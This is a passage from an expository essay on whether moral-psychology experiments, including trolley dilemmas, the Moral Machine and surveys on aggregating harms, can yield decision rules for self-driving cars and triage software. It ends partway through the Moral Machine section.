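# Using moral-psychology experiments to derive decision rules for autonomous machines

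## The dilemmas, the experiments and the argument from one to the other

Moral psychology is the study of how people judge right and wrong. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which people read about a hard choice and say what the person facing it may do. Since about 2015 some researchers have wanted to use such experiments to derive rules for self-driving cars and other machines that act without a human at the controls. They propose to ask people what a machine may do when someone will be harmed whatever it does, look for a pattern in the answers, and write that pattern into software.

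In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail just before a crossing. The car will kill one pedestrian if it stays in its lane and another if it swerves. In a second dilemma, a hospital's triage system, software that ranks patients for treatment, allots a drug in short supply. One patient needs the whole stock to survive, while five others would each survive on a fifth of it. The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) described the drug case, with doctors in place of software, in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. She took the usual response to be that we give the drug to the five, with regret.

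Both cases are distributive dilemmas, choices in which every option harms someone or fails to help someone, so the chooser decides who bears the loss. The term is a little wider than the usual "moral dilemma", which Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, apply to situations where every available option leads to comparable harm. The hospital case qualifies, although nobody there injures anyone, because the patients who go without the drug are left to their illness. There is no distributive dilemma if the car can still stop in time or the hospital has enough of the drug for six.

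### Permissible, required, preferred, blameworthy

A programmer who wants to use people's verdicts on such a choice has to know which kind of verdict they are giving. An act is *permissible* if it is not morally wrong, and *required* if it would be wrong to do anything else. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, asked people about the driver of a trolley whose brakes have failed, with five workmen on the track ahead and one on a side track. Everyone she asked said that the driver may turn the trolley toward the one. Some said that the driver must, while others would not go that far and even felt some discomfort at the idea of turning it. They all agreed that turning is permissible but disagreed about whether it is required, and so about whether the driver may also go straight on.

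A *preferred* option is the one a person would rather see happen, or would pick. Someone can prefer that the car swerve without thinking it wrong for the car to stay in its lane. People can also approve of a policy without wanting to live under it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) found that people's moral approval of cars programmed to minimize deaths, even at their passengers' expense, was stronger than their desire to buy one.

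A person is *blameworthy* for an act if they deserve blame for it, which depends on what they knew and intended. A nurse who gives the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle has done something she ought not to have done, but she may deserve no blame.

Thomson argues that ranking the options from better to worse is not enough to show which are permissible, so a ranking cannot replace these distinctions. In her example, a surgeon has poisoned five patients for their money, and they now need organs. He repents. If he lets them die, he will have killed five people. If he cuts up a healthy visitor to the clinic and distributes the organs, he will have killed one. Thomson accepts that killing five is worse than killing one, but she still holds that the surgeon may not operate.

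### What a program needs

A machine runs on a *decision rule*, a procedure that takes a description of the options and returns one of them. The first gap between the experiments and the software is that a moral judgment may not select an option. Suppose everyone agrees that the car with failed brakes may hit either pedestrian. That is complete as a moral judgment, since a human driver could go either way and do no wrong, but it can't serve as an instruction to the car, because the program has to return "stay" or "swerve" and the judgment allows both.

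Let *A* be the set of options and *P(A)* the options in *A* that people judge permissible. A decision rule *d* returns exactly one option, *d(A)*, and it agrees with the judgments if *d(A)* is in *P(A)*. If *P(A)* contains a single option, that option is required, so the programmer has no choice. If there are two options and *P(A)* contains both, every rule agrees with the judgments, including one that always swerves and one that never does. If people think every option is wrong, *P(A)* is empty and no rule agrees with them.

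How much a moral principle can leave open is clear from an example in Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. A car is about to hit a mother and her child. If it swerves left it kills only the child, if it swerves right it kills only the mother, and if it stays on course it kills both. Suppose the programmer accepts impartiality, which means leaving facts such as age and sex out of the decision. That tells the programmer what to ignore and nothing else, so the car still needs a decision rule, and several rules are compatible with ignoring age:

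| Decision rule | What it returns for the mother and child |
|---|---|
| Never swerve | Both die |
| Choose at random among all three courses | A one-in-three chance of each outcome, so a one-in-three chance that both die |
| Save as many lives as possible | Swerve, with no instruction about which way |
| Discard the course that kills both, then choose at random | One dies, and each has an equal chance |

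"Save as many lives as possible" is not a complete decision rule for this case, because it doesn't decide between two of the options. The last row completes it by adding a random choice, and Paulo and colleagues suggest such combinations for situations like this. Always swerving right, which would kill the mother every time, would also complete the rule and be equally impartial in their sense.

### From the trolley to the self-driving car

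The dilemma of the car with failed brakes derives from the runaway tram in Foot's 1967 essay on abortion and the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm one foresees but does not intend, even when it would be wrong to aim at that harm. Foot tested it on pairs of cases. In one pair, the driver of the tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working, and a judge can save five hostages from rioters only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both choices would save five people at the expense of one, yet we say without hesitation that the driver should steer toward the one man, and most of us are appalled at what the judge would do. Foot also paired a case about rationing a scarce drug with one in which doctors kill a man to make a serum from his body and save several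 patients.

Foot had once been convinced that the doctrine of double effect explained these contrasts. In the essay she argued instead that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The doctors with the scarce drug are choosing whom to help. The judge would have to injure one person in order to help others, so he cannot decide by the numbers alone.

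Thomson turned the tram into a trolley and went on altering the story, usually one feature at a time. In her best-known version, the driver has fainted and the choice falls to a passer-by standing next to a switch. He can let five people die, or throw the switch and kill one. If killing one were always worse than letting five die, he would have to leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought he was permitted to throw it. She then looped the side track back to the main line, so that only the body of the man on it would stop the trolley from reaching the five. She reported that some people feel more discomfort at turning the trolley in this version, but she doubted that an extra bit of track could make a major moral difference.

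Kahane, in *The Armchair and the Trolley*, describes this method as starting with intuitions about particular cases and trying to uncover the principles implicit in them. Philosophers mostly used their own intuitions, along with those of whoever they happened to ask. The idea of surveying more people is older than Foot's tram. In 1905 Frank Chapman Sharp gave undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin a questionnaire that included a case about a railway switchman whose own child was the one person in danger on the other line. But systematic experiments began only around the turn of this century. In 2001 the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues presented people in a brain scanner with a set of dilemmas, including the trolley problem, and many other laboratories took up the material.

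Lillehammer (2023), in *Trolley dilemmas from the philosopher's armchair to the psychologist's lab*, explains that psychologists liked these cases as a way to study the contrast between utilitarian thinking, which judges an act by the total good and harm it causes, and deontological thinking, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better total. Philosophers were turning to experiments at about the same time. Gaitán, Aguiar and Viciana (2024), in *The Experimental Turn in Moral and Political Philosophy*, trace experimental philosophy to a complaint that philosophers relied too heavily on their own intuitions, and that anyone who wants to understand a concept such as permissibility should find out how ordinary people use it.

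Researchers began applying these dilemmas to self-driving cars in the mid-2010s. In 2014 the philosopher Jason Millar described a self-driving car about to enter a narrow mountain tunnel when a child trips and falls in the road. The car can either kill the child or hit the wall and kill its passenger. In October 2015 Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan followed with the first version of their paper, declaring in its original title that autonomous vehicles need "experimental ethics". A human driver in an emergency reacts fast and without deliberation, so there is little point in telling that driver in advance whom to hit. Paulo and colleagues point out that with a self-driving car it becomes possible for the first time to determine the consequences of an unavoidable accident beforehand, because somebody has to write the program. A question that philosophers had used to probe moral principles now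 looked like one that an engineer might have to answer. Surveys multiplied, the largest being the Moral Machine, an online experiment with 2.3 million participants.

### How the experimenters ask

Most of the evidence comes from *vignette studies*, in which people judge short cases that vary in controlled ways. The wording of the 2025 experiment by Paulo and colleagues is typical. Participants imagined a self-driving car that had to run over either a doctor or a homeless person, and said whether such cars should be programmed to run over the doctor, run over the homeless person, or alternate between the two. Other versions replaced the victims with a man and a woman or with a child and an elderly person, and replaced alternation with a random choice or with staying on course. Combining the three pairs of victims with the three versions of the last answer gave nine vignettes, and each of the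 102 participants judged all nine. When two vignettes differ in only one element, a difference in the answers suggests that this element affected people's judgments.

A *forced choice* offers two options and no way to decline or to treat the parties alike. Every response picks one option, which makes the data easy to analyse, but the design doesn't distinguish someone who thinks one option is wrong from someone who finds both acceptable and slightly prefers one.

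Varying one element at a time becomes slow when there are many elements. A *conjoint design* varies a lot of them at once. The computer assembles each scenario at random from a list of features (how many people stand on each side, their ages, whether they are crossing legally and so on), each participant answers a handful of scenarios, and the researchers recover the influence of each feature from the pooled answers. The usual measure is the average marginal component effect. For age, say, it is

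effect of age = Pr(spared, if young) − Pr(spared, if old),

with both probabilities averaged over all the combinations of the other features. Suppose that each scenario in the age comparison sets young against old and that participants must spare one side. The two probabilities then add up to one, and an effect of 0.50 means that participants spared the young side in 75% of choices and the old side in 25%. An effect of zero means an even split. The number describes a tendency across a great mixture of scenarios, and in some particular scenario the majority may well go the other way.

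In virtual-reality experiments, participants act in a dilemma instead of reading about it. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reports an experiment in which people drove a simulated car into moral dilemmas, and it offers the results as guidelines for driverless vehicles. Such an experiment records where a person steers, but not whether they consider that course permissible or required. According to Gaitán and colleagues, dissatisfaction with vignettes and surveys has led experimental philosophers to look for other methods, including some that economists use to study behaviour and some in which participants explain their views at length.

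### The derivation

Researchers can run all of these experiments just to learn how people think. Edmond Awad, a co-author of the Moral Machine, has said that its original purpose was purely descriptive. But in 2018, as LaCroix recounts in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad and two of his co-authors joined in proposing a voting-based system that would automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions about dilemmas. Others in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral constraints into software, use survey answers as a benchmark, meaning a dataset together with a measure of how well a program performs on it. The closer the program comes to the average participant, the higher it scores. LaCroix describes this as treating survey data as a proxy for moral facts. He cites Sütfeld and colleagues, who explicitly recommend that ethical models for autonomous vehicles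 should aim to match the decisions humans make in the same context.

Spelled out, the route from the experiments to the machine has four premises:

1. The experiments measure what people hold permissible for a machine.
2. These judgments form a stable pattern.
3. A programmer can write the pattern as one rule over what a machine can observe, probabilities included.
4. A machine ought to do what such a rule says.

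If all four are true, a machine ought to act on a rule that researchers derive from the experiments.

Premise 1 involves two separate steps. The first goes from people's answers, which may concern what they prefer or what they would do, to what they hold permissible. The second goes from a human agent to a machine, since the classic trolley cases put a person at the switch. Premise 2 requires stable verdicts. The same person should give the same verdict when an experimenter rewords a case, and different people should agree closely enough to form a common pattern.

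Whether premise 3 holds depends on how vignettes differ from real driving. The reader of a vignette learns that the pedestrian is a doctor and that she will die. A car has camera images and distance readings, from which its software might estimate a 30% chance of killing one person if the car brakes in its lane and a 10% chance of killing two if it swerves. The rule has to take estimates like these as inputs and return a single option in every case, including cases where people would permit either.

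Premise 4 is the only premise about what ought to happen; the others are about people's judgments and what software can do with them. Someone could accept that the public has a clear and stable view, and that a programmer could code it without loss, and still ask why a machine should act on it.

What follows tests these premises, beginning with the number of people on each side.

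## How much the number of people counts

In the hospital's drug case, the one patient and the five others will all die without the drug, so the two groups differ only in size. Kneer and Viehoff call this a "pure" number conflict in *Partial Aggregation*. In a "mixed" conflict the harms differ too, as when a surgeon can save either one patient from death or a thousand from paraplegia (paralysis of both legs). Kneer and Viehoff consider mixed conflicts far more realistic, since doctors and health services constantly weigh rare, severe illnesses against common, milder ones. A program can handle a pure conflict by counting people, but in a mixed one it also needs a way to compare death with paraplegia.

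### Equal harms, unequal groups

Foot assumed that the drug should go to the five. John Taurek disagreed in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), arguing that we have no obligation to save the five rather than the single patient. Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), where he restated Taurek's arguments as premises and conclusions and attacked them one by one.

Taurek argued that if the drug were David's, he could take it himself without doing wrong, and that what is permissible for David must be permissible for us, unless we have some special obligation to the others. So we may give David the drug. Parfit answered that David's permission is *agent-relative*, meaning that it allows him to save himself but doesn't allow other people to save whomever they like. If I may keep my own arm rather than give it up to save a stranger's life, it hardly follows that a bystander, who loses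 nothing either way, may save my arm and let the stranger die. Taurek's reasoning would even permit a bystander to relieve one stranger's minor pain and leave another in agony, since most of us think the person in minor pain may refuse to swap places with the one in agony.

Taurek also considered the case where David is our friend. Many people would say we may then save him instead of the five. Taurek thought a real duty to save five lives could hardly give way to a mere preference, so there can't be such a duty. Parfit replied that it matters how close the friend is. If David is only someone we happen to like, we should save the five. If we love him, saving the five would be a great sacrifice, and a duty that doesn't require such a sacrifice may still bind us when no sacrifice is needed.

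The deepest disagreement is about whether suffering can be added up across people. Taurek denied that five deaths are a worse outcome than one, because nobody suffers the total. Many people can each have a minor headache without anyone having a migraine. Parfit pointed out that we already compare sums within a single life, such as when someone decides that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine. He saw no reason why "more suffering" should lose its meaning when the headaches are spread across fifty people.

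Taurek said he would flip a coin to choose between saving one person and saving five, which gives each of the six a 50% chance and so expresses equal concern for all of them. Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, attributes this to an "Equal Greatest Chance" principle, which says that everyone should have the same chance and that this chance should be as high as possible. According to *A New Taurek Problem*, Taurek would still flip the coin with hundreds of people on one side. Sanders considers a more extreme case, with ten billion lives against one.

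Parfit thought that equal concern supports the opposite conclusion: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He did see a reason to flip a coin when we can save either of two people from death, since flipping does no harm and gives both a chance. If one person stands to lose their life and the other an arm, flipping still gives the second person a chance, but someone may die to save another's arm. Parfit thought this outweighed the case for flipping. He thought the case for flipping was also outweighed in the choice between David and the five.

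Taurek claimed only that a rescuer may save either group. Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, notes that people often mistake him for a defender of a duty to hold a lottery. In the notation introduced earlier, *P(A)* contains both options, so a program that always saves the five is consistent with both Taurek's view and Parfit's.

Even Taurek accepted a reason to save the larger group in one kind of case. Lecture notes from Pomona College describe islanders who buy a boat together and agree in advance that its captain will save as many people as she can. If a volcano erupts with eighty people at one end of the island and twenty at the other, an islander who moves around unpredictably has an 80% chance of being among the eighty, so the agreement gives everyone the best chance of survival. A programmer is in a similar position, because the rule exists before anyone knows who will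 need rescuing. But nobody has asked the public to agree to the rule, and some people may be much more likely than others to end up in the smaller group.

### Making numbers count without adding people up

Several philosophers share Taurek's doubts about sums but still want to save the larger group. Frances Kamm's "balancing argument", as Henning presents it, concerns a castaway, A, on one island and two others, B and C, on another. A rescue boat can reach only one island. A's interest in survival balances B's, which leaves C's interest to tip the decision toward the island with two people. T. M. Scanlon argued along similar lines in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). If the rescuer flips a coin between the islands, C can complain that he is deciding as if she were not there.

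Michael Otsuka objected that the argument adds B's and C's interests together, because C breaks the tie only if B's interest is still counted against A's. Someone who compares people one at a time finds a tie between A and B and another between A and C, and two ties don't favour either island.

A *weighted lottery* goes between Taurek's coin and always saving the larger group. Everyone gets an equal share of the lottery, and people whom we can save together pool their shares. For David and the five, that gives:

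| Procedure | David's chance | Chance of each of the five | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 1 in 6 | 5 in 6 | 4.3 |
| Always save the five | 0 | Certain | 5 |

Henning lists Kamm, Jens Timmermann and Ben Saunders among the defenders of weighted lotteries. Such a lottery gives the larger group better odds and still leaves David a chance, but one time in six, five people die so that he can be saved.

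Henning himself thinks the rescuer should always save the larger group, and his argument doesn't depend on how much each group stands to lose in total. He argues that because the castaways' lives are at stake, they have a claim to a say in the decision as well as a claim to help. The rescuer can help only one island, but she can give everyone an equal say. She should give each castaway as much influence as she can without favouring anyone, and Henning argues that majority rule does this. If all the castaways vote for their own rescue, the larger group wins.

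His support for majority rule comes from a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952. The theorem covers votes between two options in which people may abstain. May showed that majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions: it always produces a result, which may be a tie; the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote; the two options are treated alike; and if the result is tied or already favours an option, and one voter moves toward that option, that option wins.

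Henning argues that the obligation is to follow the voting procedure, and that the totals do not make the outcome right. This is his reply to the objection that counting votes is just another way of adding people up. If all three castaways radio the captain and ask her to flip a coin, he holds that she should flip it even if she thinks they are making a tragic mistake, since their lives are at stake and not hers. If she can't reach them, she should go by her best estimate of how they would vote, and without other information she may assume that each wants to live.

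*Lottery voting* is a rival way of giving everyone an equal say. The rescuer draws one ballot at random and follows it, which turns the vote into a weighted lottery. Henning objects that if chances matter that much, people should also be able to vote on the chances, and then a single voter can manipulate the result. Suppose eight of nine people vote for a 90% chance of going to the first island. The ninth wants 80%, so she votes for 0%, and the average of the nine ballots is exactly 80%.

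Those who defend summing across people and at least some of their critics agree that the rescuer should save the larger group, but for different reasons. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) offers another argument for saving the larger group, one that starts from individuals. Committed supporters of weighted lotteries reject this conclusion.

### When the harms differ too

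Health services usually handle mixed conflicts by *full aggregation*. They multiply the severity of a harm by the number of people it affects and choose the option with the larger product:

value of an option = severity of the harm it prevents × number of people spared.

If the severity of a harm is multiplied by the number of people affected, a minor harm to enough people can equal or exceed any larger harm. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) give an example using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year in full health counts as one and a year in poorer health counts as less. A person who dies at twenty instead of eighty loses sixty QALYs. A person with a very mild ailment who loses a thousandth of a QALY in each of those sixty years loses 0.06 in total. On the standard calculation, a thousand such ailments are as bad as the death. Under a Norwegian proposal that triples the weight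 of gains to people facing large health burdens, it would take three thousand ailments to equal the death.

This gives plausible answers when the harms are close. Kneer and Viehoff take it as intuitively clear that we should save a thousand people from paraplegia rather than one from death. But full aggregation also implies that, for some number of people, we should spare each of them a short, mild migraine and let someone die, which many philosophers find deeply implausible. *Partial aggregation* is an attempt to keep the first verdict without the second. The best-known version is a rule by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, "Aggregate Relevant Claims", or ARC, with five clauses:

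1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, and anyone with nothing at stake has none.
2. Claims compete if we cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the help would improve the person's well-being, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is *relevant* if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
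5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

One part of clause 3 can apply without the other. Parfit asked whether we should save one person with arthritis from blindness rather than save any number of blind people from arthritis. Anyone not helped ends up both blind and arthritic, so the one person's claim is stronger only because sight is the larger gain. Parfit thought that if we would not always help that one person, our real concern in such cases may be for whoever would be worst off.

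Clause 4 does the work that separates ARC from full aggregation. Write *s* for the strength of a claim and *m* for the strength of the strongest claim competing with it. The simplest version of the clause uses a fixed fraction *r*:

a claim counts if *s* ≥ *r* × *m*, and otherwise it counts for nothing.

If *r* is zero, every claim counts, which is full aggregation. If *r* is one, no claim weaker than the strongest competing claim counts. ARC uses a value in between. Suppose *r* is one tenth, and a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, from paraplegia 60, and from a migraine 0.1. A claim then needs a strength of at least 10 to count against a death. Paraplegia meets this threshold, so a thousand cases add up to 60,000 and outweigh a single death. A migraine does not, so even a billion migraines add up to nothing. Under full aggregation, 1,001 migraines would outweigh the death.

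In Kamm's sore throat case, you have enough medicine to save either A or B from a lethal illness. If you save B, there will be enough left over to cure C's sore throat, which otherwise lasts a week. Full aggregation breaks the tie in favour of B and C. Kamm thought curing a sore throat too trivial a benefit to deprive A of an equal chance of survival, and called such benefits "irrelevant goods". Under ARC, the sore throat does not count either, because C's claim competes with A's claim to be saved from death. The two deaths count equally, at 100 each, so ARC permits a coin toss.

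### Tomlin's objection and the price of avoiding it

ARC runs into trouble when each side contains a mixture of harms. The philosopher Patrick Tomlin found a case in which adding far more people to the winning side makes it lose. The following figures are only illustrations. Let death have a strength of 100, a severe harm 10.1 and a mild harm 2, and keep *r* at one tenth. One person in the first group is dying, while ten people in the second group face the severe harm. A severe harm just clears the bar of 10, so the second group wins by 101 to 100. Now add one person facing the mild harm to the first group, and a billion to the second:

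| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Total before the additions | 100 | 101 |
| People added, each facing a harm of 2 | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Strongest claim competing with theirs | 10.1 | 100 |
| Strength they need in order to count | 1.01 | 10 |
| What they add to the total | 2 | 0 |
| Total after the additions | 102 | 101 |

The first group now wins. Its one mild harm counts because the worst harm on the other side is severe, while the billion identical harms on the other side don't count because the first group includes a death. That violates the principle that claims of equal strength should have equal weight in the decision, which Kneer and Viehoff call "Equal Consideration for Equal Claims."

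Victor Tadros proposed a repair, which Aart van Gils and Tomlin refined. On their view irrelevance is *local*, meaning that a stronger claim makes a weaker one irrelevant only when the two are compared directly. The weaker claim can still count against others. The procedure starts by matching the strongest claims with the claims on the other side that are relevant to them and cancelling those that balance. It then repeats this with whatever is left until only one option has any claims remaining. In Tomlin's case, it takes all ten severe harms to cancel the death. The single mild harm then cancels one of the billion, leaving 999,999,999 in the second group, so the procedure correctly favors that group.

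The repair conflicts with Kamm's verdict in the sore throat case. Once A's claim has cancelled B's, C's sore throat is the only claim left, so a machine following the local view would always save B instead of flipping the coin. A programmer has to give up either Kamm's verdict or the equal treatment of equal claims, unless some further refinement preserves both.

Henning extends his voting argument to mixed conflicts and gets a different version of partial aggregation. People with a trivial stake get no vote, and everyone else gets a vote weighted by their stake. An interest is relevant, and so earns a vote, if it is the strongest one at stake or is close in strength to another relevant interest. When the choice is only between saving a life and saving any number of fingers, the fingers don't count. If other people are at risk of losing a leg, the fingers do count, because a finger is close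 to a leg and a leg is close to a life.

The result depends on which options are available. Suppose there are enough people at risk of losing a leg to outvote one dying person, and enough at risk of losing a finger to outvote both. Henning saves the legs over the life, the fingers over the legs, and the life over the fingers. If all three options are open, he saves the fingers. That looks irrational in a single decision-maker, since a hospital that preferred the life to the fingers would switch to the fingers once it could also treat the legs. Henning's defence is that the rescuer acts for a different electorate each time, and there is no reason to expect different electorates to agree. That may satisfy a philosopher, but an engineer would have to accept software whose choice between two options can flip when it detects a third, even if it does not take the third.

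### What the surveys found

Both sides of the argument over partial aggregation appeal to common sense, but until recently there was little evidence about what people actually think. In 1996 Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 university students how many people they would have to cure of a lesser condition to produce the same benefit as saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. For a pea-sized cyst on the hand, 40.5% said no number would be enough. For a benign brain growth that causes constant headaches, only 4.8% said so. Luptakova and Voorhoeve point out that this question concerns the amount of benefit. Someone can believe that curing a million cysts does more good in total and still think it wrong to let ten people die to cure them.

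In their own survey, participants in the UK advised a health director who could fund only one of two programmes. One would cure a fatal autoimmune disorder; the other would cure either paraplegia or a nail disease that causes minor discomfort. Participants first said which programme should have priority if each would cure 100 people. Those who chose the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to make the two equally worth choosing, or that no number would be large enough. The analysis included the 389 participants who ranked the severity of the conditions as intended.

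Of the participants, 71% said that no number of people with nail disease would be large enough to outweigh the fatal cases, but only 13% said this about paraplegia. As partial aggregation predicts, 33% let some number of people with paraplegia outweigh the fatal cases, but no number with nail disease. Another 12% answered as full aggregation predicts, and 12% always put the fatal disorder first.

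The remaining 44% gave answers that none of these principles can explain. The most common such answer gave equal priority to curing 100 people of paraplegia and curing 100 of the fatal disorder, although these participants had rated the fatal disorder as worse. Some may have been unwilling to choose, but Luptakova and Voorhoeve note that a follower of Taurek could also give that answer. If someone may save her own legs rather than a stranger's life, and a bystander may adopt anyone's permissible point of view, then the bystander may side with either group. They estimate that this reasoning could account for around 20% of participants.

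Kneer and Viehoff recruited 383 people across three experiments and analysed the answers of 324 of them. In the first, a Dr Smith can open one operating room, which would treat ten patients per quarter with one condition or a larger number with a milder one. Participants said how large that number would have to be before Dr Smith should choose the milder condition, or that he never should. Kneer and Viehoff adapted all four conditions from Ubel's study: the appendicitis, the brain growth, the cyst and chronic knee damage. The table gives the share who said that no number would be enough:

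| Condition of the ten patients | Brain growth | Knee damage | Cyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| Brain growth | | 56% | 82% |
| Knee damage | | | 86% |

Across the six comparisons, 58% of participants gave this answer in some cases but not all, and Kneer and Viehoff count them as partial aggregators. Another 39% gave it every time, and only 3% never did. These shares are less reliable than the British ones, because attention and comprehension checks reduced the sample from 127 to 77. Still, full aggregation was unpopular in both surveys. The line between harms that add up and harms that don't is much harder to locate. For appendicitis against the cyst, 94% in this survey refused to name a number, against 40.5% in Ubel's study. Part of that gap may well come from asking what the doctor should do rather than which option brings more benefit.

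The second experiment replaced the sore throat in Kamm's example with a headache. A king cobra has bitten two women, and Sally has antidote for only one of them. If she saves Ms Jones, she can also treat Mr Jones. Some of the 109 participants were told that he had a mild headache that would pass in half an hour, and 55.2% of them said that Sally should flip a coin. The others were told that he was about to develop a chronic disease that would cause a mild headache roughly once a week. Only 21.6% of this group chose the coin, while 66.7% said that Sally should save Ms Jones and treat her husband. Many people thus share Kamm's intuition about a trivial benefit, which counts against the local view, but support for the coin falls sharply when the benefit is larger.

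That makes a single fraction *r* look too simple. In the operating-room experiment, 94% of participants thought no number of cysts with monthly pain could outweigh ten lives. So people who let a weekly headache break a tie between two lives probably wouldn't think that enough weekly headaches could outweigh a life. The participants and ailments were different, so this is only suggestive, but a harm may have to be far greater to outweigh a difference between the two sides than to break a tie.

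The third experiment tested an explanation of where people draw the line. Voorhoeve had proposed to derive the line from *personal prerogatives*, our permission to put ourselves first up to a point. On his account, a harm is relevant to a death if a person may refuse to bear it even when bearing it would save someone's life. Losing both legs would qualify, but a migraine would not. If people think this way, those who hold that no number of lost fingers outweighs a life should also hold that we must give up a finger to save a life.

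Kneer and Viehoff put both questions to 138 people. In a scenario set in a hospital near a sawmill, 65.9% would always save one patient with a fatal head injury rather than any number of severed fingers. Participants then imagined a stranger trapped in a burning building and chose the most serious injury they would be morally required to accept to rescue the stranger. Of those who had refused to let fingers outweigh a life, 40.7% said they need not accept even the loss of one finger, which contradicts Voorhoeve's account. A larger share of those who did let fingers outweigh a life, 60.3%, said the same. This difference was statistically significant and in the direction his account predicts, but the correlation between the two judgments was small and fell just short of significance (*r* = .16, *p* = .063). Kneer and Viehoff rightly add that a survey cannot refute Voorhoeve, since his claim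 concerns which prerogatives we really have. But the results undermine the hope of using people's views about self-sacrifice to determine which harms can together outweigh a life.

A conference abstract from 2026, *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs*, repeats the snakebite experiment with 309 participants and finds the same pattern. When the mild headache was at stake, 65.4% chose the coin. When the chronic headache was at stake, 36.6% chose the coin and 58.8% chose the better outcome. The results did not differ significantly whether people imagined making the choice themselves or read about somebody else making it.

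The abstract also describes a version of the problem set in an emergency service. A shift leader has one ambulance and two accidents, and both drivers will be paraplegic unless treated in time. When the second accident also involved a person with a bruised ankle, about half of the participants chose to flip a coin. When that person would lose a finger, about 60% sent the ambulance there and a third still chose the coin. But when the driver would lose a finger as well, nearly everyone sent the ambulance to that driver. People seem more willing to let an extra harm decide where the ambulance goes when it adds to one person's need than when it falls on someone else.

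In a final study, 207 participants considered a terrorist drone that would kill five civilians in whichever of two buildings it hit, one ordinary and one special. To spare a beautiful garden, 46% chose which building it would hit instead of flipping a coin, and 82% did so to spare a landmark. More than 91% said that the two groups of civilians had equally strong claims. Many of those who chose to spare the landmark therefore did not think that the people inside it mattered more. They accepted that people with equal claims can be denied an equal chance of survival when enough else is at stake, even if that is a building.

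### Writing it down as a rule

ARC would take only a few lines of code, but the code would need numbers that the surveys do not contain. The legal scholar Barbara Fried, whose criticism Kneer and Viehoff report, distinguishes two unanswered questions: how many cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and which harms are relevant to which. Luptakova and Voorhoeve say that their design gives no insight into how people answer the second question. It also does not show whether people compare a harm with the strongest competing claim, as ARC does, or use a fixed cut-off below which a harm never counts against a life.

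Health authorities have had to fill such gaps by setting thresholds themselves. According to Luptakova and Voorhoeve, the Dutch healthcare institute holds that an illness that deprives a patient of less than 0.1 QALY a year gives no claim to public money that could go to life-saving treatment. Above that threshold, it pays up to €20,000 per QALY gained for lighter burdens, €50,000 for middling ones and €80,000 for burdens over 0.7. This shows that limited aggregation can be applied as an administrative rule. But the institute cited no evidence of public attitudes when it defended the policy, and no survey described here would produce a threshold of 0.1 rather than 0.05.

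For pure conflicts the programmer's task is easier. Saving the larger group is permissible on most of the views above, including Taurek's, and participants in the Moral Machine leaned strongly toward sparing more people. When the groups are equal in size and the harms are the same, a random choice is easy to implement and popular. The machine should probably still choose randomly when the only difference is something like a passing headache. However, participants in the studies were asked what the agent *should* do, so their answers don't show whether they would think it wrong not to choose randomly.

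These findings apply to a narrow class of cases. Kneer and Viehoff assume that nobody in the dilemma has a prior claim to special treatment and that no one imposes harm intentionally. The decision-maker in their vignettes is a doctor or a passer-by, never a machine. Henning restricts his argument to rescues, where everyone suffers if the rescuer does nothing and so has an interest in some decision being made. He does not extend it to cases where saving several people means actively injuring one, which is what a car would do if it swerved into one pedestrian to spare five.

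## Who is affected: age, sex, status and impartiality

The patients and castaways in the last section differed only in number and in how much they stood to lose. But a car's software may be able to tell a child from an old man, and a hospital's records contain every patient's age and sex, so a programmer has to decide whether the machine may use such facts. The largest experiment on the question seems to show that people want the machine to use them. Much of the later research tests whether that result is real or comes from how the experimenters asked.

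### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report results from a game-like website they opened in June 2016. Visitors see two drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed. In one, the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other it swerves and kills another. Visitors answer "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the drawings. The site collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories.

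Each group has one to five members, drawn from twenty characters that include children, elderly people, doctors, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session has thirteen dilemmas. Twelve focus on six attributes, with two dilemmas each for species, age, sex, fitness, social status and number. In these twelve, the computer also varies three more attributes at random: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The thirteenth dilemma is completely random.

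How the characters are paired affects what the results mean. In the dilemmas about sex, every female character faces her male counterpart; for example, a female doctor faces a male doctor. In the dilemmas about age, a child may face an adult or an elderly person, and an adult may face an elderly person, so the "young" character is sometimes an adult. For social status, Awad and colleagues compared only homeless people with executives.

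They measured the influence of each attribute by its average marginal component effect. Some attributes needed a narrower comparison. Passengers can't jaywalk, so they estimated the effect of being a passenger only from dilemmas without traffic lights. They estimated the effect of obeying the law only from dilemmas in which one group of pedestrians crosses legally and another illegally.

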